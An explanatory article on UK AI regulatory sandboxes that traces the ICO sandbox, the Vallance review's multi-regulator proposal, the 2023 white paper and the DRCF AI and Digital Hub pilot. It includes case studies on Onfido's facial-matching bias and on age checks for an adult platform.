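# The ICO Regulatory Sandbox in UK AI policy: the Vallance review, the 2023 white paper and the DRCF AI and Digital Hub

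## What a regulatory sandbox is, and what the ICO's offers

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited arrangement in which an organisation develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. Only some sandboxes relax rules for participants. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has run a sandbox since 2019 for products that use personal data, and AI developers have used it from the start. In March 2023 a government review led by Sir Patrick Vallance recommended an AI sandbox run by several regulators. An advice service, the DRCF AI and Digital Hub, followed in 2024, and in 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab with power to suspend rules.

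The case for involving several regulators is that no single one fully covers some products. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four regulators coordinate their work, imagined a large retailer with an AI customer assistant. The assistant recommends goods, arranges returns, starts refunds and applies personal discounts, using customers' profiles and purchase histories. The ICO would look at how the retailer handles that data, and at whether the assistant makes decisions with serious effects, such as an offer of credit, without meaningful human involvement. If the assistant recommends store credit or insurance, the retailer may need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and may have to meet the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. If it searches other shops' websites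 to compare prices, it could count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would then expect the retailer to assess the risk that users encounter illegal content, or content harmful to children. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) would look at unfair terms, refunds that customers cannot get, and any exchange of sensitive information with competitors. Much of this depends on the facts of the case, but a retailer planning such a product would ordinarily have to approach each of the four regulators separately.

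The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up the DRCF in July 2020. The FCA was an observer at first and became a full member in April 2021. The launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, says that regulating online platforms called for closer cooperation than the three founders already had. New duties were also coming. The government was inclined to make Ofcom the regulator of online harms, the ICO had a code on children's data before Parliament, and the CMA was leading a taskforce on competition in digital markets. The forum has no basis in statute. It takes no decisions and gives its members no formal direction, so it has no rules of its own to enforce or lift, and it can offer firms only what its members' powers allow.

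### Supervision, advice and relaxation

Arrangements called "sandboxes" vary greatly in what a firm can rely on. They differ in whether the law changes for the participant and whether the regulator is later bound by what it has said.

*Supervised development within existing law* means that a regulator works with a firm on a particular product, over a period and to an agreed plan. The law does not change. The regulator is not bound by its own views, although it may promise to treat honest mistakes leniently.

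*Informal advice* is a regulator's non-binding view of how existing rules apply to a product a firm has described. The law stays the same here too, and the regulator can later change its view. The firm gets an answer without a plan or continuing supervision. The ICO runs a free service of this kind, Innovation Advice, alongside its sandbox. In *Innovation opportunities*, it invites developers of AI agents to use both.

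*Temporary relaxation* means that someone with the legal power to do so suspends or modifies a requirement for named participants for a limited time. In Britain, suspending a requirement like this is usually called "disapplying" it. The law changes for the participant, so the regulator cannot punish a firm for breaching a duty that does not currently apply to it.

Supervision and advice differ by degree, depending on how long the regulator stays involved and what it promises about enforcement. Relaxing rules is clearly distinct from both, because a regulator needs a legal power to do it.

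The FCA's sandbox, the precedent for the ICO's, contains all three. In its plan for the Treasury, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the FCA described a "safe space" for testing without all the usual regulatory consequences. The first round, in July 2016, drew 69 applications, of which the FCA accepted 24, according to its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). On its current *Regulatory Sandbox* page, the FCA offers supervised tests under a restricted authorisation, informal steers that firms follow at their own risk, and waivers of its own rules, though not of national or international law. Two more of its tools, individual guidance and "no enforcement action" letters, fit none of the definitions because they commit the FCA without changing the law. The FCA promised in 2015 that it would take no action against a firm that acted on its guidance. The ICO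 chooses not to bind itself in this way.

### From application to exit

The ICO opened its sandbox to applicants in spring 2019 as a "beta" phase. It received 64 applications by the May deadline (ICO, 2019) and chose ten. It planned for each to stay no longer than 12 months. The pandemic arrived about six months in, and nine of the ten left between June 2020 and March 2021, according to the ICO's review of the phase. The sandbox reopened in July 2021. Since then the ICO has chosen projects by theme, and its *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report* lists children's data, data sharing in fields such as health and law enforcement, and new technologies such as privacy-protecting tools.

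Organisations of any size, including public bodies, may apply, and the service is free. Participants get time with ICO staff, but *The Guide to the Sandbox* says the ICO provides no hosting environment, so they must supply their own computing. The product must use personal data in an innovative way and have some potential public benefit. It must also be at a stage where advice can still change it, so the ICO accepts products that have not yet launched or whose use of data the organisation expects to scale up significantly.

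Applicants first submit an expression of interest. If the project fits the current themes, the ICO arranges a call to ask about the public benefit and where the organisation wants help. The ICO provides the full application form only after a successful call. Accepted applicants may have to wait for a place.

The ICO and the participant then have up to a month to agree a plan. It can set the limits of any test, safeguards, milestones and reporting requirements, and the ICO checks progress against it at regular review meetings. Participants may process personal data live only for a pilot, internal development, or testing and demonstration, and must tell the ICO beforehand. The ICO can require them to inform the people whose data they use, or to arrange compensation for losses a test causes. Each participant also writes an exit plan so the work can stop at any point with as little harm as possible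 to those people. Either side can withdraw on two weeks' written notice.

An engagement lasts at most 12 months, according to the ICO's *What will happen when we exit the Sandbox?*. At the end, the ICO writes an exit report, which it normally publishes after showing the participant a draft. The ICO makes the final decision on the contents. If both sides agree and the ICO thinks it appropriate, it adds a "statement of regulatory comfort". The ICO forbids participants to advertise a product as "ICO-approved", according to *During the Sandbox*.

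### How far the ICO's comfort goes

The ICO offers participants what it calls "comfort from enforcement". If a company inadvertently breaks data protection law while developing or testing its product, the ICO undertakes to talk to the company and establish the facts before deciding whether to act. It expects enforcement to be rarely appropriate if the company has looked for risks and reduced them, reported any actual or potential breach at once, followed the ICO's steers, stopped the processing in question and dealt with the ICO's concerns in good time. The ordinary duty to report a serious data breach within 72 hours still applies.

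This comfort lasts only for the sandbox period. Once a participant has left, the ICO promises only to take the earlier engagement into account, and it is more likely to act against a company that kept relevant information from it. The comfort can also end sooner, for instance if the ICO ends a company's participation because it failed to put a required safeguard in place. It applies only to the ICO, so courts and other regulators can still take their own view, and customers keep their rights.

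The advice is similarly provisional. The ICO would "have regard to" what it said in the sandbox, but it reserves the right to take a different position later, for example because of a court judgment or new information. Participants may ignore the advice, at the risk of breaking the law.

The ICO sandbox offers supervised development within existing law, with a conditional promise about enforcement. Under the ICO's terms, participants get no exemption from data protection law and must go on obeying every law that applies to them. Their data protection duties come from the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the Data Protection Act 2018 and regulations on electronic communications. These are all legislation, whereas the FCA's waivers apply to a rulebook that the FCA writes. In a January letter to the Prime Minister, the ICO (2026) confirmed that some real-world testing of emerging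 technologies "is currently not permissible under data protection rules" and said it was preparing options for legislative change.

### Onfido and the bias in its face matching

That may sound like a thin offer. One of the first ten projects gives a fairer idea of its value.

Onfido checks identities remotely. A bank's new customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and Onfido's software estimates whether the document is genuine and whether the two faces match. The company recognised that its software probably worked less well for some groups than for others. To measure the gap, it had to sort faces into groups, and the useful groups came close to ethnicity. Data protection law treats ethnicity as "special category" data, which organisations may use only on listed grounds. Onfido therefore had to create sensitive data about people to find out whether it was treating them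 fairly. It joined the sandbox in July 2019 to learn how to do this lawfully, and the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020) gives the answers.

The ICO first had to settle who was responsible for the images. In data protection law, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the duties, while a "processor" acts on a controller's instructions. AI suppliers usually count as processors for their clients, and the ICO agreed that Onfido was probably a processor when it ran a check for a bank. But when Onfido pooled images from many clients to train its models, it was making its own choices about method, and the ICO thought this made it a controller. Onfido therefore needed its own legal basis. The ICO suggested "legitimate interests", which obliges a company to weigh its purpose against the interests of the people concerned. The original plan did not cover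 these questions, so the ICO widened the project when the problem surfaced.

The ICO thought the biometric data Onfido used in training was unlikely to be special category data, because Onfido was not using it there to identify anyone. But it thought Onfido's labels, which grouped people by the country that issued their documents, were likely to reveal racial or ethnic origin. Onfido could probably still use the labels under a provision of the Data Protection Act 2018 for monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment. It could not use them to make decisions about a particular person, and had to stop using a person's data if that person objected. The provision would not apply if the work was likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and Onfido needed a written policy on compliance and on how long it would keep the data.

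The ICO could not fully answer how Onfido should ensure that the people whose faces it analyses are informed. Onfido seldom deals with them directly and relies on contracts that oblige its clients to inform them. The ICO named no further steps for Onfido to take and said it was still working out its thinking on privacy notices in AI supply chains.

Onfido retrained its models and undertook to keep using a mixture of the methods it had tried. The ICO wrote that the company had "reportedly" reduced the bias significantly, but gave no figures. Biometric Update's *Onfido working to eliminate demographic differences in biometric facial recognition technology* reported Onfido's own figures, a tenfold improvement overall and a sixtyfold improvement in false acceptances (matches between two different people) for faces of African descent. Onfido did the engineering, and the sandbox provided legal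 assurance. That assurance was limited, since the ICO concluded only that it "appears likely" that Onfido had complied, and only for this research project, but it is still useful to a company unsure whether it may label faces by origin at all.

### The sandbox in 2026

The ICO was still admitting projects in 2026. As of July, the most recent entrant on its *Latest news* page was Zebbingo, a project on child-centred AI that joined in February. IDUN Technologies and Tribela, a social media platform for young people, joined in September 2025. The *Latest news* and *Current projects* pages together list at least seven entrants in 2024, including a West Yorkshire Police machine-learning tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse and an AI system that predicts falls among elderly people. Neither page is a complete register, so the true numbers may be higher, but the sandbox takes only a handful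 of projects a year.

The sandbox is not quick either. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on the Cancer Awareness Trust, which is building a free digital guide to cancer, came out in March 2026, almost two years after the trust entered. Some of that time may have been spent writing the report.

In February 2026, Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* (2026) reported that the ICO aimed to finish restructuring into the Information Commission that year, with a new board and a new corporate strategy. On 30 July, still using its old name, the ICO said that it planned to speed up and clarify its existing sandboxes, and that a sandbox with exemptions from data protection law would need primary legislation (MLex, 2026). It also acknowledged that the existing sandboxes are of limited help with problems that involve several regulators. The retailer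 with the AI assistant could take its questions about customer data to the ICO's sandbox, but the ICO gives feedback there only on data protection law. Questions about store credit, online search and refunds would have to go to the other three regulators.

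## The multi-regulator AI sandbox proposed in 2023

In March 2023 Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, proposed an AI sandbox in which a firm such as that retailer could deal with several regulators at once. Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had announced the review behind it at the Autumn Statement of November 2022 to find out how regulation could help new technologies attract investment and reach the market. Two technology entrepreneurs, Priya Lakhani of the education software company Century Tech and Matt Clifford of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, advised Vallance on the digital part. They worked "hand-in-hand with industry", according to *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023). *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023) made the sandbox its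 first recommendation and also covered access to public data, self-driving vehicles, drones, cyber security and satellites, leaving life sciences and green industries to later reports.

### The case for a shared sandbox

More than ten regulators had digital technologies directly within their remits, Vallance wrote, and their mandates often overlapped and could contradict each other. A small firm might have to deal with several of them, or might not know which to approach. He did not list the regulators or give an example of two of them making contradictory demands of an AI product. His case study was a space mission, which needs an operator's licence from the Civil Aviation Authority, a ground station licence from Ofcom and possibly an export licence. The separate applications had delayed some launches. Such delays are a real problem, but many AI products need no licence. When the government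 made the same argument two weeks later, its example was an invented insurer whose pricing algorithm fell under data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law. It also cited over 130 responses to a 2022 policy paper, which it said showed a need for more coordination. The overlap is plausible, but most of the evidence that it was holding AI back was testimony.

Vallance also argued that technology often develops faster than regulators can respond, but he reported industry's view that, for emerging digital technologies, "there is a greater risk from regulating too early". A sandbox suits both concerns because it lets regulators see new products early without having to commit to rules for them.

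In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023) objected that Vallance had not weighed this against the view, common outside industry, that regulating too late is the bigger danger. That criticism of the March report is fair. Vallance (2023) had given the claim a somewhat broader basis in a February letter to Hunt under the same title, where he listed it among themes drawn from talks with innovators and regulators and from published principles of good regulation. He still gave no example of an AI product that premature rules had stopped. The government's white paper later cited his review for the claim that rushed regulation would risk stifling innovation, but left out that this was industry's view.

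The evidence on skills is better, because it came from regulators describing their own difficulties. The Civil Aviation Authority and the ICO were among the regulators that told Vallance they struggled to recruit and keep AI and data specialists, whom private companies also wanted. Government research found uneven AI expertise among regulators and attributed this mainly to recruitment. Vallance's successor, Dame Angela McLean (2023), added in the November *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* that regulators with more freedom over pay reported fewer problems.

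But a shortage of specialists is also an argument against a sandbox, which needs the same people. In his February letter, Vallance listed "capacity" as a separate challenge, because sandboxes take a lot of staff time and regulators found it hard to keep them going on existing budgets. He left capacity out of the list of challenges in the March report, although he did ask for money to set up the sandbox and recruit specialists quickly.

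Vallance thought regulators had too little reason to take risks. He wrote that the rewards for authorising something new were unclear and that regulators struggled to trade off duties such as safety, competition and consumer protection, so they could end up putting lower risk ahead of innovation. McLean later reported that regulators expected more blame if an innovation did harm than credit if it brought growth. This too is testimony, and neither she nor Vallance estimated how many worthwhile products caution had kept off the market. Sanchez-Graells objected to treating caution as a failing. He also asked why regulators with conflicting duties would find it easier to agree inside a sandbox, and whether they would vote. He cited competition law, which the CMA and sector regulators both enforce, as a case where coordination had already proved difficult. Vallance's report has no procedure for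 settling such disagreements.

Vallance wrote that he understood "from our engagement with industry" that the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the top places to build foundational AI companies, which meant until some time between March 2024 and March 2025. He added that other countries were moving faster to offer clarity and friendly rules, but he named none and gave no figures. Even if he was right, the need to act quickly did not favour a sandbox over, say, a fast advice service.

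Vallance cited the FCA's sandbox as evidence that sandboxes work, telling Hunt that it had let many small firms test products with consumers and had helped make the UK a leader in financial technology. The government later said that the sandbox had worked with over 800 businesses and brought them to market an estimated 40% faster on average. These gains may not carry over to AI. A sandbox can shorten the wait for the authorisation that many financial firms need before they can trade, but many AI developers face no such wait.

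### What Vallance specified

Vallance wanted the sandbox running within six months, by mid-September 2023. He defined a regulatory sandbox as a live testing environment with "a well-defined relaxation of rules", where innovators could experiment under closer supervision "without the risk of fines or liability". Firms would have a limited time to test their products in the market with real consumers. At the end, the participating regulators would make a joint decision on regulations or licences, which Vallance called a "guaranteed output", although approval was not guaranteed. The regulators would also use what they had learned to improve the rules.

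Vallance also recommended that projects be in areas where the technology was ready for a breakthrough, and that they help with a social problem or build on a British strength. Regulators should advertise the scheme at home and abroad, publish eligibility criteria and deadlines, and give feedback to all applicants, including rejected ones. They should consider ethics, privacy and consumer protection from the start, decide early what impact they wanted, and share the lessons with the rest of the market. Ministers should consider setting targets for innovation. Vallance suggested starting in areas where the rules were uncertain, such as generative AI and AI-based medical devices.

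Vallance's plan had the DRCF convene the regulators, including some from outside its own membership. Medical devices would have required an outside regulator from the start, because the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates them, is not a DRCF member. Vallance wrote that the new sandbox "could link closely" with the ICO's on products that use personal data, but did not explain how. Sanchez-Graells asked whether such a product would have to go through one sandbox or two. Vallance also listed advice services for innovators among the possible complements to the sandbox, and described one that the DRCF was already developing. In his plan, such advice would not replace live testing.

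The legal part of the specification was the hardest to meet. The ICO's sandbox suspends no rules, so it would not meet Vallance's definition of a sandbox. Regulators could promise not to fine participants, and the FCA could waive its own rules, but none could suspend an Act of Parliament without a power to do so, or stop an injured customer from suing. Vallance acknowledged that some of his proposals "may require legislation", without saying which, and six months would have been very little time to pass it.

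Vallance's proposal can also be read more modestly, since he included relaxing rules in his general definition of a sandbox but named no particular exemption when he listed the features of the proposed one. Regulators could perhaps have started with promises about enforcement and waivers of the few rules they controlled. This would have helped firms somewhat, but fallen well short of freeing them from liability.

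The technology industry's trade association, techUK, supported the recommendation. It argued that AI products often span several remits, so a shared sandbox would encourage regulators to coordinate where the rules were uncertain and would let firms test new products safely. Its conditions were that the DRCF get more capacity and money to bring in other regulators, that the lessons be shared with the whole market, and that the government involve industry in carrying out the plan. techUK had taken part in the review and counted the sandbox among its "key victories", so its approval is not independent evidence that the idea would work. Its point about resources carries more weight because critics made it too. Sanchez-Graells thought Vallance had assumed that cooperation would cost regulators nothing extra. That overlooks the funding Vallance asked for, but Vallance never said how much the sandbox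 would need.

### The government's acceptance and the white paper

The government accepted all of Vallance's recommendations on 15 March 2023, the day of the Budget. It promised to engage the DRCF and other regulators "immediately" to prepare a sandbox based on the features and principles he had set out, but it did not commit to a launch date. It described sandboxes as places to test ideas and work out with regulators how the rules apply, and did not mention relaxing the rules.

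The details came on 29 March in a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The government set out five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust.
- They should be appropriately transparent and explainable.
- They should be fair.
- Someone should be clearly accountable for them.
- People should be able to contest harmful outcomes and seek redress.

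Existing regulators would apply the principles within their remits, and the government would introduce no new law at first. It expected to require regulators later to "have due regard" to the principles, but only if the voluntary approach proved insufficient. A central team in government would monitor risks, support sandboxes and help regulators to coordinate. Without early legislation, regulators would have to run any sandbox under their existing powers.

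The government also decided against creating a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing regulators. Sanchez-Graells would have preferred a single AI authority with a permanently open sandbox, which would bring in other regulators as each project required. He feared that a sandbox under the DRCF would become a de facto AI regulator with nobody clearly accountable for it. He also found it odd to assume that a new regulator could not coordinate with the others when the plan already relied on regulators doing so. His criticism was reasonable, but setting up an authority would have taken much longer than six months.

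On the sandbox itself, the government compared four models by the number of sectors and regulators involved, and gave an existing example of each.

| Sectors | Regulators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | The FCA's sandbox |
| Several | One | The ICO's sandbox |
| One | Several | A pilot on machine learning in medical diagnosis by the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator |
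| Several | Several | The DRCF's planned advice service |

The government chose to pilot a sandbox for one sector with several regulators, and to add sectors over time. It had not picked the sector, but wanted one with heavy investment in AI, demand from firms, and regulators keen to work together.

The government distinguished between two kinds of sandbox. In some, firms try out products in real or simulated conditions, often under relaxed requirements. In others, technologists and regulatory experts advise a firm over several months. The government preferred advice because it thought this would bring benefits soonest, and said it would explore a test environment later. This plan kept the multi-regulator part of Vallance's recommendation, which the government had accepted two weeks earlier, but postponed the live testing.

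### Gaps that a sandbox would not fill

Other critics thought the white paper offered the public too little protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, identified "significant gaps" in the laws and regulators that dealt with AI in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). Passages quoted in Global Relay's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation* list recruitment, education, policing, benefits, tax fraud detection and retail among the areas with little or no regulation, where it was unclear who would apply the five principles. The institute also cited new legal analysis by AWO showing that safeguards for decisions made with AI did not properly protect people. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at AWO, warned in Computer Weekly's *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that the gaps could leave harms unaddressed.

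The institute was judging the white paper's whole approach, but its criticism shows a limit of any sandbox. A firm joins a sandbox to work with the regulators responsible for its product, and some products may have none. The government itself gave the example of legal services, where regulators oversee only six kinds of work, so an AI system could write wills or contracts without their supervision. Adding more regulators to a sandbox would not change that or give a dissatisfied client a new way to get redress.

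The government could reply that it had other plans for the gaps. In the white paper, it acknowledged that some risks fall between regulators, and it wanted its central team to find them and suggest changes to remits or laws. In February 2024 it promised to review regulators' powers and announced £10 million to improve their AI skills and tools. It wanted sandboxes to speed products to market, expose unnecessary barriers and reveal new trends. It did not list finding missing protections among their purposes or present the sandbox as the remedy for the gaps.

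Some academic critics saw merit in relying on existing regulators. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* credits this approach with several new initiatives well suited to their sectors, and says it might produce more. The article also raises the concern that central government increasingly wanted to promote innovation by weakening checks, which is particularly risky with general-purpose AI systems that affect many sectors at once.

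### From live testing to advice

The ICO replied to the white paper on 11 April 2023, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *One small step for machine* (2023). It already ran both a sandbox and an advice service, and it favoured advice. In *The Information Commissioner's response to the Government's AI White Paper* (2023), the ICO argued that a slow, intensive testing environment could help only a limited number of businesses and would mainly suit those that need authorisation before launch, such as makers of medical devices. It said timely advice would help more firms that only wanted to know how the law applied to them. This fits the ICO's experience with its own sandbox, which takes a handful of projects a year. But the ICO's argument left a good case for live testing of medical devices, which were one of the two areas where Vallance had suggested starting.

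The ICO also wanted the service to cover all digital innovation, because innovators' questions were unlikely to be only about AI. It asked the government to find out what developers wanted before building the service, and to discuss funding. It insisted that advice come from regulators, independently of government, because firms need to know that following it will reduce their risk of enforcement.

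The DRCF was already developing such an advice service, which needed no new legal powers. It had begun researching the service in April 2022, months before Hunt commissioned Vallance, and had a grant from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a government scheme for regulatory experiments, to continue until the end of August 2023. In its *Response to the Government's White Paper*, the DRCF suggested that the findings could inform the AI sandbox.

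The government's consultation closed on 21 June. It drew 359 written submissions, excluding blanks and duplicates, of which 132 came from businesses, trade unions and trade associations and 28 from charities and campaign groups. Respondents strongly supported an AI sandbox, according to the UK government's formal response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The largest share favoured the two models with several regulators. Healthcare and medical devices were the most popular sector, followed by financial services and transport, though no sector had majority support. The government did not publish figures for these answers. None of its four questions about sandboxes asked respondents to choose between advice and live testing.

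In that response, published on 6 February 2024, the government said it would fund the DRCF AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service run by the DRCF's four members. It had concluded from the consultation and the Pioneer Fund research that it could add most value by helping innovators from many sectors deal with several sets of rules. This reversed its earlier plan to start with a single sector. The consultation supports involving several regulators, but it does not explain why the service should offer only advice. The hub also served the most popular sector poorly, because the MHRA was not one of the four regulators.

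Some respondents had suggested offering firms access to datasets or accreditation for their products as incentives to take part. The government replied that these incentives would best suit a supervised test environment, and left them out because the Hub would concentrate on helping firms comply with the law. It promised to review what else innovators needed once it had the pilot's results. The government's reply came almost five months after Vallance's six-month deadline.

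## The DRCF AI and Digital Hub: joint advice in practice

The government committed to an advice service months before it published that response. On 19 September 2023, a few days after Vallance's deadline, its *New advisory service to help businesses launch AI and digital innovations* announced over £2 million for a year-long pilot. The government said the announcement "delivers on" its commitment to a multi-regulator sandbox, which it now described as a way for firms to learn how different sets of rules affect their products. It did not explain there why it had dropped live testing. The closest thing to an official reason is the white paper's earlier claim that advice would bring benefits soonest.

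### How the sandbox became an advice service

The DRCF's own project had focused on advice from the start. Its £199,391 grant was for a report on "whether and how" to introduce a joint advice service, according to the UK government's *Projects selected for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (2022)*. The ICO led the work.

On 17 March 2023, two days after the government accepted Vallance's recommendations, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to the DRCF about working together on an AI sandbox. The DRCF's interim chief executive, Bethan Watts, replied on 5 April. In *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, Watts (2023) pointed to the sandboxes that the ICO and the FCA already ran and to the advice project, but did not offer to run a sandbox.

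The DRCF hired the design consultancy EY Seren to find out what firms wanted. Over 12 weeks, more than 60 innovators took part in interviews, workshops and tests. EY Seren's *DRCF Multi-agency Advice Service Final Recommendations Report* (2023) lists the 13 ideas from this work, including drop-in sessions, mentoring, a directory of certified consultants and a DRCF quality mark. None was a place to test products live. The regulators picked four of the ideas and merged them into a service that would answer firms' questions and publish the answers as case studies.

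EY Seren reported strong support for the merged proposal. This is reasonable evidence that firms wanted a single route to several regulators, but the research did not compare advice with live testing, so it does not show that firms preferred advice. The evidence of demand was weaker. EY Seren ran a trial application form for five days, and nine people completed it while 16 gave up partway. It recommended a pilot partly to find out how many firms would apply. The DRCF later credited this research with winning government funding (*New report*, 2023).

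### A query's path through the Hub

The Hub opened on 22 April 2024. Organisations of any size could apply free of charge if they met four tests, which the DRCF's *AI and Digital Hub* page sets out:

- The product, service or business model had to be innovative. The DRCF counted small advances as well as radical ones.
- It had to use AI or be largely digital.
- It had to benefit consumers, businesses or the UK economy.
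- The question had to fall within the remits of at least two of the four DRCF regulators.

Firms used the application form to describe their product, set out their question and say whether they had already searched the regulators' websites or taken legal advice. The regulators could refuse a query if the Hub was full or if one of them was investigating the product. If a question was for only one regulator, they referred it to that regulator.

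Many applicants did not know the rules well enough to ask a precise question, so the Hub's staff began talking to them early to work out what they needed to know. The regulators aimed to reply within eight weeks of the day the DRCF formally accepted a query, which did not include the time it spent considering the application.

Policy and legal specialists from the regulators then wrote the reply together, with one regulator in the lead. Every regulator involved had to approve the draft through its own procedure. Directors from all four met fortnightly to oversee the Hub and deal with problems.

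The firm received a single reply, which did not bind the regulators. Under the DRCF's conditions, it could show the advice only to its lawyers and auditors unless the regulators agreed otherwise, and it could not claim their endorsement. The reply ended the firm's participation, though it could still ask the regulators to clarify their advice. The DRCF then consulted the firm about confidential details and published an anonymised case study.

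The Hub offered less protection than the ICO's sandbox, where participants get a conditional promise of leniency. If a firm's plans appeared to break the law, the Hub's staff would tell the firm, but they could also pass the matter to colleagues, and every regulator could still take enforcement action. EY Seren had found that innovators wanted to discuss difficult problems with regulators "without fear of repercussions", but the Hub did not give them that assurance.

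### Keeping children off an adult platform

A firm that the DRCF calls Business F was building a platform where adults could share intimate images safely. It asked how to make its age checks "highly effective", the standard the Online Safety Act sets for keeping children away from pornography. Ofcom and the ICO replied on 24 February 2025, and the DRCF published the anonymised answer as *Ensuring Highly Effective Age Assurance on a User-to-User Service* (2025).

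Ofcom first advised that Business F was probably running a "user-to-user" service, because its users would share images with each other. It assumed that many of these images would count as pornography. User-to-user services that allow pornography had until July 2025 to introduce highly effective age checks. If the checks normally kept children out, Business F could conclude that children were unlikely to use the platform, and would avoid further duties to assess and reduce the risks to them. Different rules would apply if Business F published pornography itself, and Ofcom left the company to confirm that it did not.

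Ofcom then listed methods that could be good enough. They included checks through a user's bank, credit card or mobile operator, matching a photograph of the user to an identity document, and estimating age from a face. Asking users to tick a box saying that they are adults would not do. Nor was it enough to pick a method from the list, because the whole process had to meet four criteria:

- *Technical accuracy* is how well the method determines age in laboratory conditions.
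- *Robustness* is how well it does so in actual use.
- *Reliability* means that the results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence.
- *Fairness* means that the method avoids or minimises bias and discrimination.

The ICO explained that data protection law does not require age checks to be highly effective, but that every check uses personal data. It recommended a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data a company uses. Business F should use the assessment to justify its choice of method, with evidence from laboratory tests and live use. The company should collect only a proportionate amount of data, decide how long to keep it, and give users a prominent way to challenge a wrong result. It would also need clear agreements with any outside company that checked identities for it.

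In the advice on mobile phones, the ICO raised problems that a company asking only Ofcom could more easily have missed. British mobile operators block adult content until customers prove they are over 18, so Ofcom treats a lifted block as a sign that the user is an adult. The ICO warned that the person who pays the bill may not be the person using the phone, and that relying on mobile checks alone would shut out adults without a mobile contract.

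But the regulators mostly answered separately. A table assigns each numbered paragraph to one regulator or the other, except the last, about their work together, which they share. Ofcom told Business F that online safety and data protection were not a trade-off. In practice, a company may need more data to be more certain of someone's age, and the regulators left Business F to decide how much was proportionate, which is the hardest judgement. Most of the reply applies published guidance to the company's situation, which is useful to a start-up without a legal department, but it does not approve any particular system.

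The case study's file name contains the date 11 September 2024. If Business F applied on that date, it waited 166 days for an answer, which came less than three weeks before a deadline for assessing the risk of illegal content on its platform. Part of the wait may have been for Ofcom's guidance, since the reply relies on a statement Ofcom had only recently published. Ofcom and the ICO have since issued a joint statement on age checks. In *Ofcom and ICO joint statement on age assurance*, the law firm RPC called it the clearest joint account so far of what the two regulators expect.

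The other seven questions, summarised in the DRCF's *Case Studies*, were just as specific. One firm asked whether an advertisement for a financial product had to meet the same standards online, where the FCA regulates it, as on television, where Ofcom does. Another asked whether it should handle defects in other companies' software the same way as security flaws, and all four regulators replied.

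### Results and costs

The DRCF received 30 applications during the pilot. It gave full replies to nine organisations and some help to 11 more, according to its report *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). The report does not explain what the partial help was. The other ten applications did not meet the criteria or could not proceed, in some cases because the applicant stopped responding. Most applicants were small or very small businesses, and most asked about AI.

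Thirty is a low number for a free service. The DRCF's steering committee had worried during the design work that drop-in sessions would bring in more enquiries than it could handle, but few firms had heard of the Hub. The DRCF hired a marketing agency, 23Red, whose campaign was shown 3.1 million times on LinkedIn and nearly tripled web searches for the Hub. Applications rose noticeably, but the total stayed small. The DRCF also blamed the timing of the launch for the slow start.

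The replies were also late, with accepted applicants waiting between 93 and 169 days against a target of 56. Innovate UK Business Connect's *How the DRCF AI and Digital Hub can support business growth* had said that successful applicants "will receive a response in eight weeks", although the DRCF itself had called the target indicative. The DRCF attributed the delays to unfinished guidance, the need to refine questions, difficulty scheduling meetings and the regulators' different approval procedures. During the year, staff sped up the process by sharing drafts earlier, which exposed disagreements sooner.

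The Hub cost £1,269,248 in total, well under the sum the government had announced. Setting it up cost £256,009, and staff during the pilot year cost £803,498. The remaining £209,741 paid for marketing, videos, the website, events and an evaluation. The total is about £63,000 for each of the 20 organisations helped, or about £141,000 for each full reply.

These averages probably overstate what a permanent service would cost, because it would not repeat all the set-up and marketing spending. The average for full replies also assigns no cost to the help given to the other 11 organisations. But neither average includes the earlier research grant or the applicants' own time. The largest unknown is how much the case studies helped other firms. The DRCF says they reached additional businesses but gives no readership figures. Even so, £141,000 would buy a lot of private legal advice, although a private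 lawyer could not tell a firm what the regulators thought.

The DRCF commissioned the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES) to evaluate the pilot, and published a summary of its findings. Participants told CSES that they understood the rules better, made decisions with more confidence and saved time and money. One said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing the requirements. Another made the UK a priority market and put more resources into it. The regulators reported closer working relationships and a better understanding of new technology.

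These accounts are believable, and some describe real business decisions. But the Hub helped at most 20 organisations, only some of which were interviewed, and all of them had chosen to apply and received free help. The summary gives no figure for the savings and mentions no comparison group, so there is no way to tell how the same firms would have fared if they had hired a lawyer or asked each regulator separately. The evaluation gives good reason to think participants valued the Hub, but it cannot show that the Hub was worth its cost.

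### The Hub against Vallance's specification

Measured against what Vallance had asked for, the Hub met little of the specification.

| Vallance's sandbox | The Hub |
|---|---|
| In operation by mid-September 2023 | Opened in April 2024, seven months late |
| Live testing with real consumers | Written advice, with no testing |
| Relaxed rules, without the risk of fines or liability | The law applied in full, and regulators could still enforce it |
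| A joint decision on regulations or licences | A joint reply that bound none of the regulators |
| Lessons shared with the market and used to improve the rules | Eight case studies and a report on the pilot |

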